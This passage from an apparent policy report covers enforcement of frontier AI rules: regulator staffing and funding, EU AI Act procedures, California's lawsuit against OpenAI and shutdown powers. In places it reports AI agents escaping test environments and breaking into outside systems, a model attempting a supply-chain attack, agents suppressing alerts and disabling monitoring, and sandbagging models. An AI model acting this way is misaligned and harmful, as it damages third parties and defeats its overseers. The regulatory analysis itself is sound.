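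Heavy use of computing power after training is harder to deal with. AISI found that giving agents more computing power while they work changes how capable they appear and how difficult a task they can complete. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and none of that use counts as training. A company can also run thousands of copies of a finished model on its own research, and data centre records won't easily show which copies are doing research and which are answering customers' questions.

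Computing power is therefore still useful for finding large undeclared training runs and deciding where to send inspectors. It is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it becomes a worse one as training gets cheaper.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have two good reasons to be wary of inspectors. A training method that gives a company a few months' lead may be worth billions of dollars, and a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Each additional person or computer with access could leak either one. The companies' own security is also imperfect. Belfield noted in 2024 that no developer met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the one meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

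Outside testers have also had security problems. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. In a more alarming incident, AI agents that AISI was running in a routine cyber test took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI has since tightened its security and says there is more to do.

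Inspectors can avoid some of these risks by sending their test to the developer's computers and watching it run there, instead of taking a copy of the model. To check later whether the developer has swapped the model, they can record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if even one weight changes. Comparing two hashes shows whether two files are the same without revealing their contents. It doesn't prove that the developer's servers are running the model the inspectors tested, so they would still have to check the servers.

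Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to analyse or summarise documents that are too sensitive to hand over, so that the auditor would see the results but not the documents. This depends on who controls the AI, because a summary from the developer's own model is no more independent than a statement from the developer. Brundage and colleagues also point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hackers hired to test their defences.

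Legal protections can remove some obstacles to inspection that technology can't. An American bank can give its supervisor a confidential memo from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold that memo from people who sue it. A similar rule for frontier developers would remove one reason for them to withhold candid safety assessments from a regulator.

Leaks by inspectors are the hardest to prevent. Someone who has spent a year inside a laboratory will remember how it trains its models, and its competitors would pay very well for that knowledge.

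## Staff, money and technical skill

Very few people can inspect a frontier developer competently, and the developers can pay them far more than a government can. A regulator that fails to hire enough of them will have legal powers it can't use.

### How many people do this work now

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Many of them do work other than enforcement, since the European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists separate units for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good". The safety unit had 38 people and the regulation and compliance unit had 34. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the safety unit at more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group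 that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

On 31 July, AP reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, but according to Soares, those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 people joined the safety and compliance units, the two units would have 110 staff in total. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for at least 200 staff in the two units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

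The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel doesn't replace full-time staff.

Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's initial €46.5 million, Transformer reported. The institute can't compel a developer to do anything, but its technical staff is more than twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit.

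CAISI started with far less. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the full amount would pay for 40 people. EconoTimes reported that New York was still hiring in November for its attorney general's new unit.

### Comparison with nuclear power, aircraft and drugs

Older safety regulators have many more staff, even allowing for how much more they regulate. The table assumes there are eight frontier developers. The nuclear and drug figures are approximate and date from 2024, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made large staff cuts.

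| Regulator | Staff | What they oversee | Staff per firm or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | 94 power reactors, plus other nuclear sites and materials | About 30 per reactor |
| FAA office for Boeing, at the time of the 737 MAX | About 45 | One manufacturer | 45, plus about 1,500 Boeing employees doing delegated work |
| FDA's drug centre | More than 5,000 | 50 new drugs approved that year, plus generics and drugs already on sale | About 100 per new drug |
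| AI Office's safety unit | 38 | 8 developers | About 5 per developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 90 technical staff | 8 developers | About 11 per developer |

The ratios for reactors and drugs are too high, because many of the employees counted also do other work. For example, the FDA's staff also review drugs that are rejected and inspect factories that have made the same drug for decades. The Boeing figure is probably the fairest comparison with frontier AI, since it covers the staff who dealt with a single large company. There were nine times as many of them as the AI Office has per developer, and they still missed Boeing's changes to MCAS.

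The full version of Stein and colleagues' *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) uses this kind of comparison to estimate how many public auditors frontier AI needs. It divides the number of auditing staff at a US agency by the revenue of the industry the agency oversees, then multiplies by $25 billion, the assumed size of the American frontier AI industry. Aviation has 1,822 auditing staff for $63 billion of revenue, or 29 per billion dollars, which gives about 720 auditors for AI. The ratio for medical devices gives about 160, and the ratio for nuclear plant cybersecurity gives well over 1,000. Credit ratings and radio equipment, where private firms do most of the checking, give fewer than 30.

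Stein and colleagues concluded that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if frontier AI is about as dangerous and concentrated as aviation or nuclear power. The estimate depends heavily on that comparison and on using revenue to measure the industry's size. If the industry's revenue quadrupled to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would imply about 2,900 people, even if there were no more developers or models to check. They acknowledge that the industry's size may not track the demand for audits, and call their figures rough approximations.

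Agencies also differ in their mix of skills. The paper reproduces figures by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo that compare the number of people who monitor companies with the number of lawyers. Monitors make up more than 90% of the two groups combined at the FDA, the nuclear regulator and the FAA, but only 3% at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Like the FTC, an attorney general's office is well equipped to prove a case once somebody has found the problem, but poorly equipped to find it.

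### How many people a regulator would need

It is more informative to start from the work itself. Suppose that there are eight developers, that each makes six major releases a year, and that six testers spend three weeks on each release. That comes to

8 × 6 × 6 × 3 = 864 person-weeks.

If a full-time employee works 44 weeks a year, release testing alone takes about 20 people. Estimating staff for the other jobs requires separate assumptions, all of which are debatable.

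| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new releases | As above | 20 |
| Building new tests | A permanent team | 20 |
| Inspecting on site | 2 inspectors per developer | 16 |
| Analysing incidents | 40 reports per developer a year, one person-week each | 7 |
| Investigations and legal work | 4 open cases, 4 people each | 16 |
| Management, security and computing | 1 person for every 4 above | 20 |
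| Total | | 99 |

The team that builds tests may look generous, but tests as elaborate as Zero Energy take months to build and quickly become too easy.

Doubling the number of developers to 16 would add about 54 people, more than doubling any other single assumption would. But a regulator can count developers, and there are unlikely to be 16 soon. The amount of testing each release needs, which the table puts at 18 person-weeks, is much more uncertain. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* estimated that, if the risks proved serious, several kinds of test would each take between 10 and 100 people for a month. These include having weapons experts probe a model for dangerous knowledge, and building tools around a model to test whether it can copy itself or deceive people.

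| Testing per release | Person-weeks | Total staff of the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Six testers for three weeks | 18 | About 100 |
| One demanding test, at the low estimate | 40 | About 130 |
| Four demanding tests, at the low estimate | 160 | About 290 |
| Four demanding tests, at the high estimate | 1,600 | About 2,250 |

A regulator could therefore need anything from about 100 people to more than 2,000, depending almost entirely on how thoroughly it tests. It could save a lot by running the full set of tests only on models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors. If each developer released two such models a year and the other four needed no testing, the 290 people in the third row would fall to about 150, close to the number Pour Demain recommended.

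These are averages, and releases aren't evenly spaced. Twenty testers can fill only three teams of six, so if four developers release models in the same three weeks, one of them has to wait or accept a less thorough test. A regulator with a legal deadline for its reviews would need spare staff, or outside specialists it could call in at short notice.

### Making the industry pay

One hundred staff would cost $40 million a year at $400,000 each, enough for a competitive salary and overheads. Split equally among eight developers, that is $5 million each. This would be 1% of revenue for a developer barely above the American threshold of $500 million, but 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion, so a levy in proportion to revenue would be fairer.

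Nuclear operators already pay about this much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Operators pay an annual fee of more than $5 million for each power reactor, plus more than $300 an hour for work on their own licences and inspections. But Congress decides how much the agency may spend. An operator that dislikes an inspector's findings can't reduce the agency's income by complaining or by taking its business elsewhere.

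New York is taking a similar approach, with a law that makes large frontier developers pay assessments to fund the state's oversight. These assessments are more useful for routine supervision than the AI Office's power to recover its costs after establishing a breach, because that power raises no money from companies that comply.

The FDA has the longest experience with fees. Drug companies have paid it to review their applications since 1992, and in fiscal year 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. In return, the agency agreed to aim for fixed review times. The US Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

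The money seems to have sped up reviews by paying for more reviewers. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of staff influenced review times more than whether fees or taxes paid for them. A government could presumably get the same speed by paying for reviewers out of taxes.

The deadlines that came with the fees may have made drug reviews less reliable. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, or to need a serious new warning, than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the analysis. If it is right, AI regulators should be careful about promising developers quick decisions in exchange for fees. The FDA also negotiates its targets with the industry every five years,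 when the law on fees comes up for renewal, which gives companies influence that nuclear operators don't have.

A regulator funded by fees is most likely to defer to the companies it supervises when they can choose a different regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking agency, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could leave by changing its type of charter. Washington Mutual provided between 12% and 15% of the agency's income. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified serious problems in the bank's mortgage lending for years, but that the agency had done little to make the bank fix them. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency.

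If a levy on eight developers funds an AI regulator, a single company could easily pay a fifth of the budget. To limit the influence this gives a developer, the levy should be compulsory, the legislature should set the total in advance, and a developer's share shouldn't depend on which official or auditor it deals with. States are more exposed to pressure than national governments because a developer can threaten to move its business, though the large markets in California and New York make that threat less convincing there.

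### Hiring and keeping specialists

Transformer found in 2025 that recent AI Office job adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following September. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

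The AI Office's hiring pool is limited further because its staff must be EU citizens and it faces political pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and can pay more than the usual civil service rates. At least two people moved there from the AI Office in 2025.

The British institute nevertheless recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google. Governments probably can't match the companies' salaries, but they may not have to if they can hire quickly and offer interesting work. There is also a useful precedent for higher pay, since Congress allows several American financial regulators to pay more than the ordinary federal scale.

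Staff who hope to leave for a job with a developer may go easy on it. The evidence from other agencies is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later left for private law firms had generally obtained tougher results, perhaps because winning hard cases showed off their skill. But *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

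An AI tester is more like the patent examiner than the securities lawyer. A securities lawyer can join hundreds of law firms, while a specialist in frontier models has only a few likely employers, all of them companies the specialist has been testing. Banning testers from joining these companies for a year would reduce the temptation to favor them but would also put off applicants. The regulator could pay people during the ban, which would add $2 million to the $40 million budget if ten left each year and each received $200,000.

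### More inspections or better-chosen ones

Hiring more inspectors may achieve little if they can't decide where to go. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who ran the auditor experiment in Gujarat, also ran one on the state's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes how they worked with the pollution board to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. Officials normally chose which plants to visit, but the extra visits had to be assigned at random.

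The plants that received the extra visits complied only slightly more often. These visits were random and turned up fewer extreme polluters, which the board was most willing to punish, than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits to those they expected to be dirtiest. The researchers estimated that an inspection the board chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a weak effect.

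This can be reconciled with the California study, in which random workplace inspections reduced injuries. That study didn't test whether inspectors could have chosen workplaces better, and random inspections can be worthwhile even if hiring another inspector to do more of them would be a poor use of staff.

This is a reason not to pass laws that require frontier AI regulators to spend equal time on every developer and release. An inspector who hears that an AI agent has escaped from a test should be free to drop a routine visit and investigate. Some checks should still be random, because officials can also use their discretion to protect a favoured company, as an FAA supervisor friendly with Southwest did.

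### Using AI to supervise AI

AI could let a small staff do more. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems will increasingly be able to do the work that regulation requires of companies, such as testing models, watching for incidents and writing reports. Some costs would remain, because an AI agent can't guard a data centre, replace a human tester where the rule requires one, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait.

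One proposal is to use "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In one example, a law restricts the export of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would come into force a month after the commerce secretary finds a tool that can identify such models with error rates of no more than 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model.

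Such a trigger would protect small companies from a law that only large ones can afford to obey. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous models could arrive before the tool does. There would then be no rule in force when it was most needed. A trigger is therefore better suited to paperwork requirements than to safeguards against catastrophe.

An error rate of 1% also means that most of the models flagged will be harmless if dangerous models are rare. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the tool will probably flag it, along with about ten harmless ones. Someone would still have to examine all 11, though that is much less work than examining 1,000.

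O'Keefe and Frazier would also let regulators inspect a company less often if it uses an approved tool properly. The company would lose this benefit if it gave the tool incomplete information or manipulated it into a favourable answer. Regulators could run their own AI systems to answer companies' questions about the rules almost immediately, without a human official reading the confidential details unless a dispute arose later.

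The savings in staff might be modest. If AI halved the work of testing releases and analysing incidents, the earlier estimate of 99 staff would fall only to about 82, because inspectors, investigators and the people who invent new tests would still be needed. A regulator would probably gain more by keeping the same staff and testing each model more thoroughly. AI is also well suited to searching complete logs for rare incidents.

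The regulator would have to be sure that the AI was performing to its full ability, and the British institute's experiment with sandbagging models showed how hard that can be to tell. A model that reads a developer's logs for a regulator might leave things out without any sign that it had done so. Officials could run models from at least two developers on the same records, with some known faults planted in them, and check whether each model reports those faults.

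## From first request to binding order: how regulators respond to a suspected breach

When a regulator suspects that a developer has broken the rules, it has to decide how forcefully to act and how soon. The EU AI Act provides a series of steps between an informal conversation and a fine, and the European Commission has started on the early ones. California has fewer steps available and went to court.

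### The steps in the AI Act

Most contact between the AI Office and a developer is informal. The office holds what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and the company discuss how the company assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice", and the office may turn to its formal powers when the dialogues aren't enough.

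An alert from the scientific panel can start the formal procedure. Under Article 90, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel's members must approve the alert, which must give the reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission can also act without an alert.

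The Commission can then send a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), published on 21 July, sets out the detailed rules. It allows evaluators all the access that the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the company to train its next model to pass the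 same tests.

When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they had with a developer in the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could count against METR and Apollo Research, which are among the groups best qualified to do the work.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to repair a model or take it off the market. The Act calls these orders "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. Before the Commission issues one, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

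Article 93 lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can order a model's withdrawal without meeting that condition, although any measure must be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article makes it easier to take a dangerous model off the market than to order a modest fix.

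| Step | What happens | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | The AI Office and the developer discuss how it meets its duties | Facilitative |
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel warns the Commission of a risk | Fact-finding |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The developer must supply documents and answers | Fact-finding, with a punitive measure for refusing or misleading |
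| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission or its experts test the model | Fact-finding, with a punitive measure for refusing access |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 and 93) | The two sides look for a solution before a formal demand | Facilitative |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The developer's own offer becomes compulsory | Corrective |
| Order (Article 93) | The developer must comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | Corrective |
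| Fine (Article 101) | The developer pays up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punitive |

Article 94 gives developers the rights that EU product-safety law gives manufacturers. The Commission must state its grounds for a measure, explain how to appeal, and normally give the developer at least ten working days to reply.

Fines require a longer procedure. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the unredacted file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

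The Commission can talk to a company first and still fine it later. It has five years from the end of a breach to do so, and every request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. This suits responsive regulation well, because the penalty stays available while the two sides negotiate.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August, so the 29 August date in a legal summary on Mondaq must be wrong. The error may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology,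 which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to that weekend.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. On training data and copyright, the Commission therefore sent formal requests only to companies that had stayed out of the talks, roughly as an enforcement pyramid would recommend. On security, it sent formal requests even though the AI Office had been in dialogue with developers of the most advanced models for a year.

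A Commission spokesman declined to name the recipients, saying that these were simple requests for information and that dialogue with all the companies continued (TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). The word "simple" is a little misleading, because Article 91 obliges the developer of a general-purpose model to supply what the Commission asks for, whereas the maker of an AI system such as a chatbot may decline to answer a simple request about it.

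OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on the July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October Virkkunen told a special meeting of the scientific panel that the Commission's requests included a question about whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

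Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached the two companies in October and asked whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face it had not accused either company of a breach.

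### Whether the research exemption covers testing

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply to the July incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Legal experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different reading from a Commission official. According to the official, the Commission won't apply the rules during the testing phase, but the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official thinks happened with Hugging Face.

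The exception for real-world tests gives this reading only weak support. The Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of an AI system outside a laboratory to gather reliable data. OpenAI was running a laboratory test that went wrong, and nobody had planned to try the agents on Hugging Face. The official's approach would also make a developer's duties depend on luck. If two developers ran the same careless test, only the one whose agents escaped and did damage in Europe would have had any duties.

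Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. That wording would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission soon after a training run crosses the threshold, which can be months before release. People familiar with the planned inquiry seem to be reasoning along similar lines, since they told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

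OpenAI could answer that Article 55 applies only to companies that already have a model with systemic risk on the market, and only to that model. As with incident reporting, this argument is stronger for OpenAI's internal model than for any Claude model already on sale.

The EU's courts will probably have to settle this. If the companies win, the Commission will have little power over internal testing until legislators change the Act, even though both of the summer's main cases began with such testing.

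### Dialogue or early penalties

Before enforcement began, a Commission official said that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Researchers and civil society groups wanted more than dialogue, and argued in a letter to the Commission's leaders that the credibility of the whole regime depends on penalties in appropriate cases, as Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

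Dialogue had produced mixed results by then. Most of the leading developers had signed the EU's code of practice and were giving the office information. But the EU had to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. More than 30 companies had stayed out of the informal talks, and the voluntary documents about the July incidents fell short. In each case the Commission could do little more than ask again until August, when it gained powers to compel an answer.

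That supports using formal powers early, but not necessarily imposing early fines. A fine within six months would have been hard anyway. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the social network X in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time. Corrective measures can take effect much sooner, so a regulator that wants to change how a company tests its next model should probably ask for binding commitments first and leave any fine until later.

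Politics may also be slowing the Commission down. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google in July under its competition rules for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened tariffs. The Commission publishes neither its requests nor the replies, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is keeping to a quiet dialogue with OpenAI out of patience or fear of retaliation. A public deadline for each stage would help them tell.

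### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta made his first formal demand of OpenAI, an investigative subpoena, in October and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He had no intermediate step comparable to an Article 93 order, because only a judge can make OpenAI change its practices.

The complaint makes two legal claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The alleged targets include software repositories and Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community.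 The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

Neither law mentions AI. Bonta probably chose them because they are much broader than SB 53, under which it is doubtful that the July break-in counts as a critical safety incident. The older laws also replace part of a difficult technical question, whether the tests were safe enough, with a more familiar one, whether the company told the truth. But a case about misleading statements is easiest to bring against a company that has made many statements, so developers may learn to promise less.

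The penalty is difficult to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted once against both named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The total could be far larger if each misleading statement counted as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

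The injunction may matter more than the money, since it could require OpenAI to contain its tests better and report on them for years. A court would then supervise changes that a specialist agency could have ordered directly. Nuisance cases can also be slow. Californian counties and cities sued makers of lead paint in 2000 and won, but the companies did not agree to a $305 million settlement until 2019.

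OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out, and it also defended its response to the July attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). If these steps work, they are what a non-punitive regulator would have asked for. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI took most of them only after an attack had become public, and that OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. No court has ruled on any of this.

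### The power to shut a model down

In November the experts advising California's governor recommended letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system that has gone wrong if the company refuses to contain it, CalMatters reported. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra wants "real shutdown authority" in law, but the legislature has not yet passed it.

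The Commission already has a similar power. Before it opens proceedings, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Several of the bills in Congress would create federal emergency powers.

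A shutdown is a corrective measure, though an expensive one for the company. Officials can compare its cost, C, with the harm it might prevent, H. If q is the chance that the shutdown prevents the harm, it is worth ordering when

q × H > C.

Suppose a ten-day shutdown costs a developer and its customers $500 million, and the feared catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The order is worthwhile if q is above 0.5%. An official who acted at that threshold would have acted unnecessarily about 199 times in 200, which would end most officials' careers. Officials are therefore likely to act too late unless the law requires them to act on small probabilities and protects them when the danger doesn't materialise. Orders should also expire quickly and include reasons, to protect companies. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no expiry date and no public reasons.

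A public release is the easiest thing to stop. An order to keep a model off the European market would not have interrupted OpenAI's July test, because the model was not on the market. California's proposal might cover internal systems, depending on how legislators write it, and the state has jurisdiction over the main laboratories. But officials can't stop a test they don't know about, and once somebody has copied a model's weights, switching off the developer's computers won't stop the copy from running.

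### Aviation's experiment with repair instead of penalties

Until 2015, FAA inspectors relied heavily on warning letters, fines and licence suspensions to respond to breaches. Under the policy introduced that year, now called the Compliance Program, an inspector who finds an honest error normally responds with a "compliance action", such as counselling, extra training or a better procedure. A compliance action is not a formal finding that anyone broke the law.

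An error qualifies if it comes from a simple mistake, a flawed procedure, a lack of understanding or rusty skills, and the pilot or company is willing and able to fix it. Intentional, reckless or criminal conduct still leads to enforcement, and repeated breaches or failure to complete the agreed fix may too. The inspector therefore bases the response mainly on the company's attitude and whether the fix works, rather than on how much harm the breach caused.

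These criteria would distinguish the July cases better than the damage does. Anthropic's misconfigured connection, which it disclosed after searching its own records, looks like an honest error. OpenAI's escape in late May might also have been one. The July break-in would be harder to excuse, because one of the company's teams had already seen an agent reach the internet and the tests had resumed after another security incident.

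The FAA does not know whether the programme has made flying safer. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the agency had not evaluated the programme's effect and had put no single office in charge of overseeing it. Inspectors were closing more cases without legal action, but that does not show whether the problems go away.

In a 2021 review of maintenance at American Airlines, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had accepted explanations that missed the real cause of the problem in 171 of 185 sampled cases. FAA inspectors also closed cases before the airline had made the promised changes or shown that they worked. An earlier review found that Southwest had operated more than 150,000 flights on used aircraft that didn't meet U.S. standards. The FAA had let those aircraft keep flying because it accepted the airline's argument that the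 risk was low.

This shows how much skill a non-punitive response takes, though fines would not necessarily have produced better repairs, since a company can pay a fine without fixing the cause. A pilot who misread a chart may need only an afternoon with an instructor, but finding out why an airline keeps making the same mistake requires inspectors who can challenge its engineers. Frontier developers are much more like airlines than pilots. A regulator should therefore keep a case open until it has tested the repair, perhaps by staging another escape attempt.

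### Silicon Valley Bank and the warnings nobody enforced

American bank supervisors deal with most problems in private. They send a bank a written finding, which they label a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more serious, a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank doesn't fix the problem, they can negotiate a private agreement, issue a public order, restrict its business or fine it. The secrecy is meant to prevent a run on deposits, which news of a serious weakness could start.

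Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published an unusually frank review of its own supervision. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review.

Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but concluded that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. In late 2021, supervisors identified six weaknesses in how it prepared for a sudden loss of cash, yet still rated its position satisfactory. In 2022 they began work on a private agreement about its management, which was still unfinished when the bank failed more than seven months later.

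The review attributed some of the delay to a change in the Federal Reserve's culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also loosened the rules for banks of this size. The Federal Reserve had some interest in blaming earlier policies, but the independent Government Accountability Office also found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate.

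The supervisors had severe sanctions available, but they failed because they treated each private warning as progress in itself. A fine would probably not have saved the bank, and would have taken money it needed. An early order to hold more cash or stop growing might have saved it, which suggests that the corrective measures in the middle of the pyramid mattered more than the punitive ones.

The AI Office could easily make the same mistake. It prefers private dialogue, it has few staff, and the companies it supervises are changing even faster than Silicon Valley Bank did. To guard against this, it could attach a deadline to every finding and move automatically to the next step when a developer misses it, unless a senior official explains in writing why the case should wait. For problems that could lead to a catastrophe, the deadline should come before the developer's next major training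 run or release.

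## Rewards, market conditions and voluntary commitments

Regulators can also reward compliance, for example with lighter supervision or a stronger position in court. Customers can reward it with contracts, and insurers with lower premiums. In Scholz's model, such rewards can make cooperation worthwhile, just as penalties can. But many of the rewards now offered to frontier developers are reduced penalties, which are worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be penalized.

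### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

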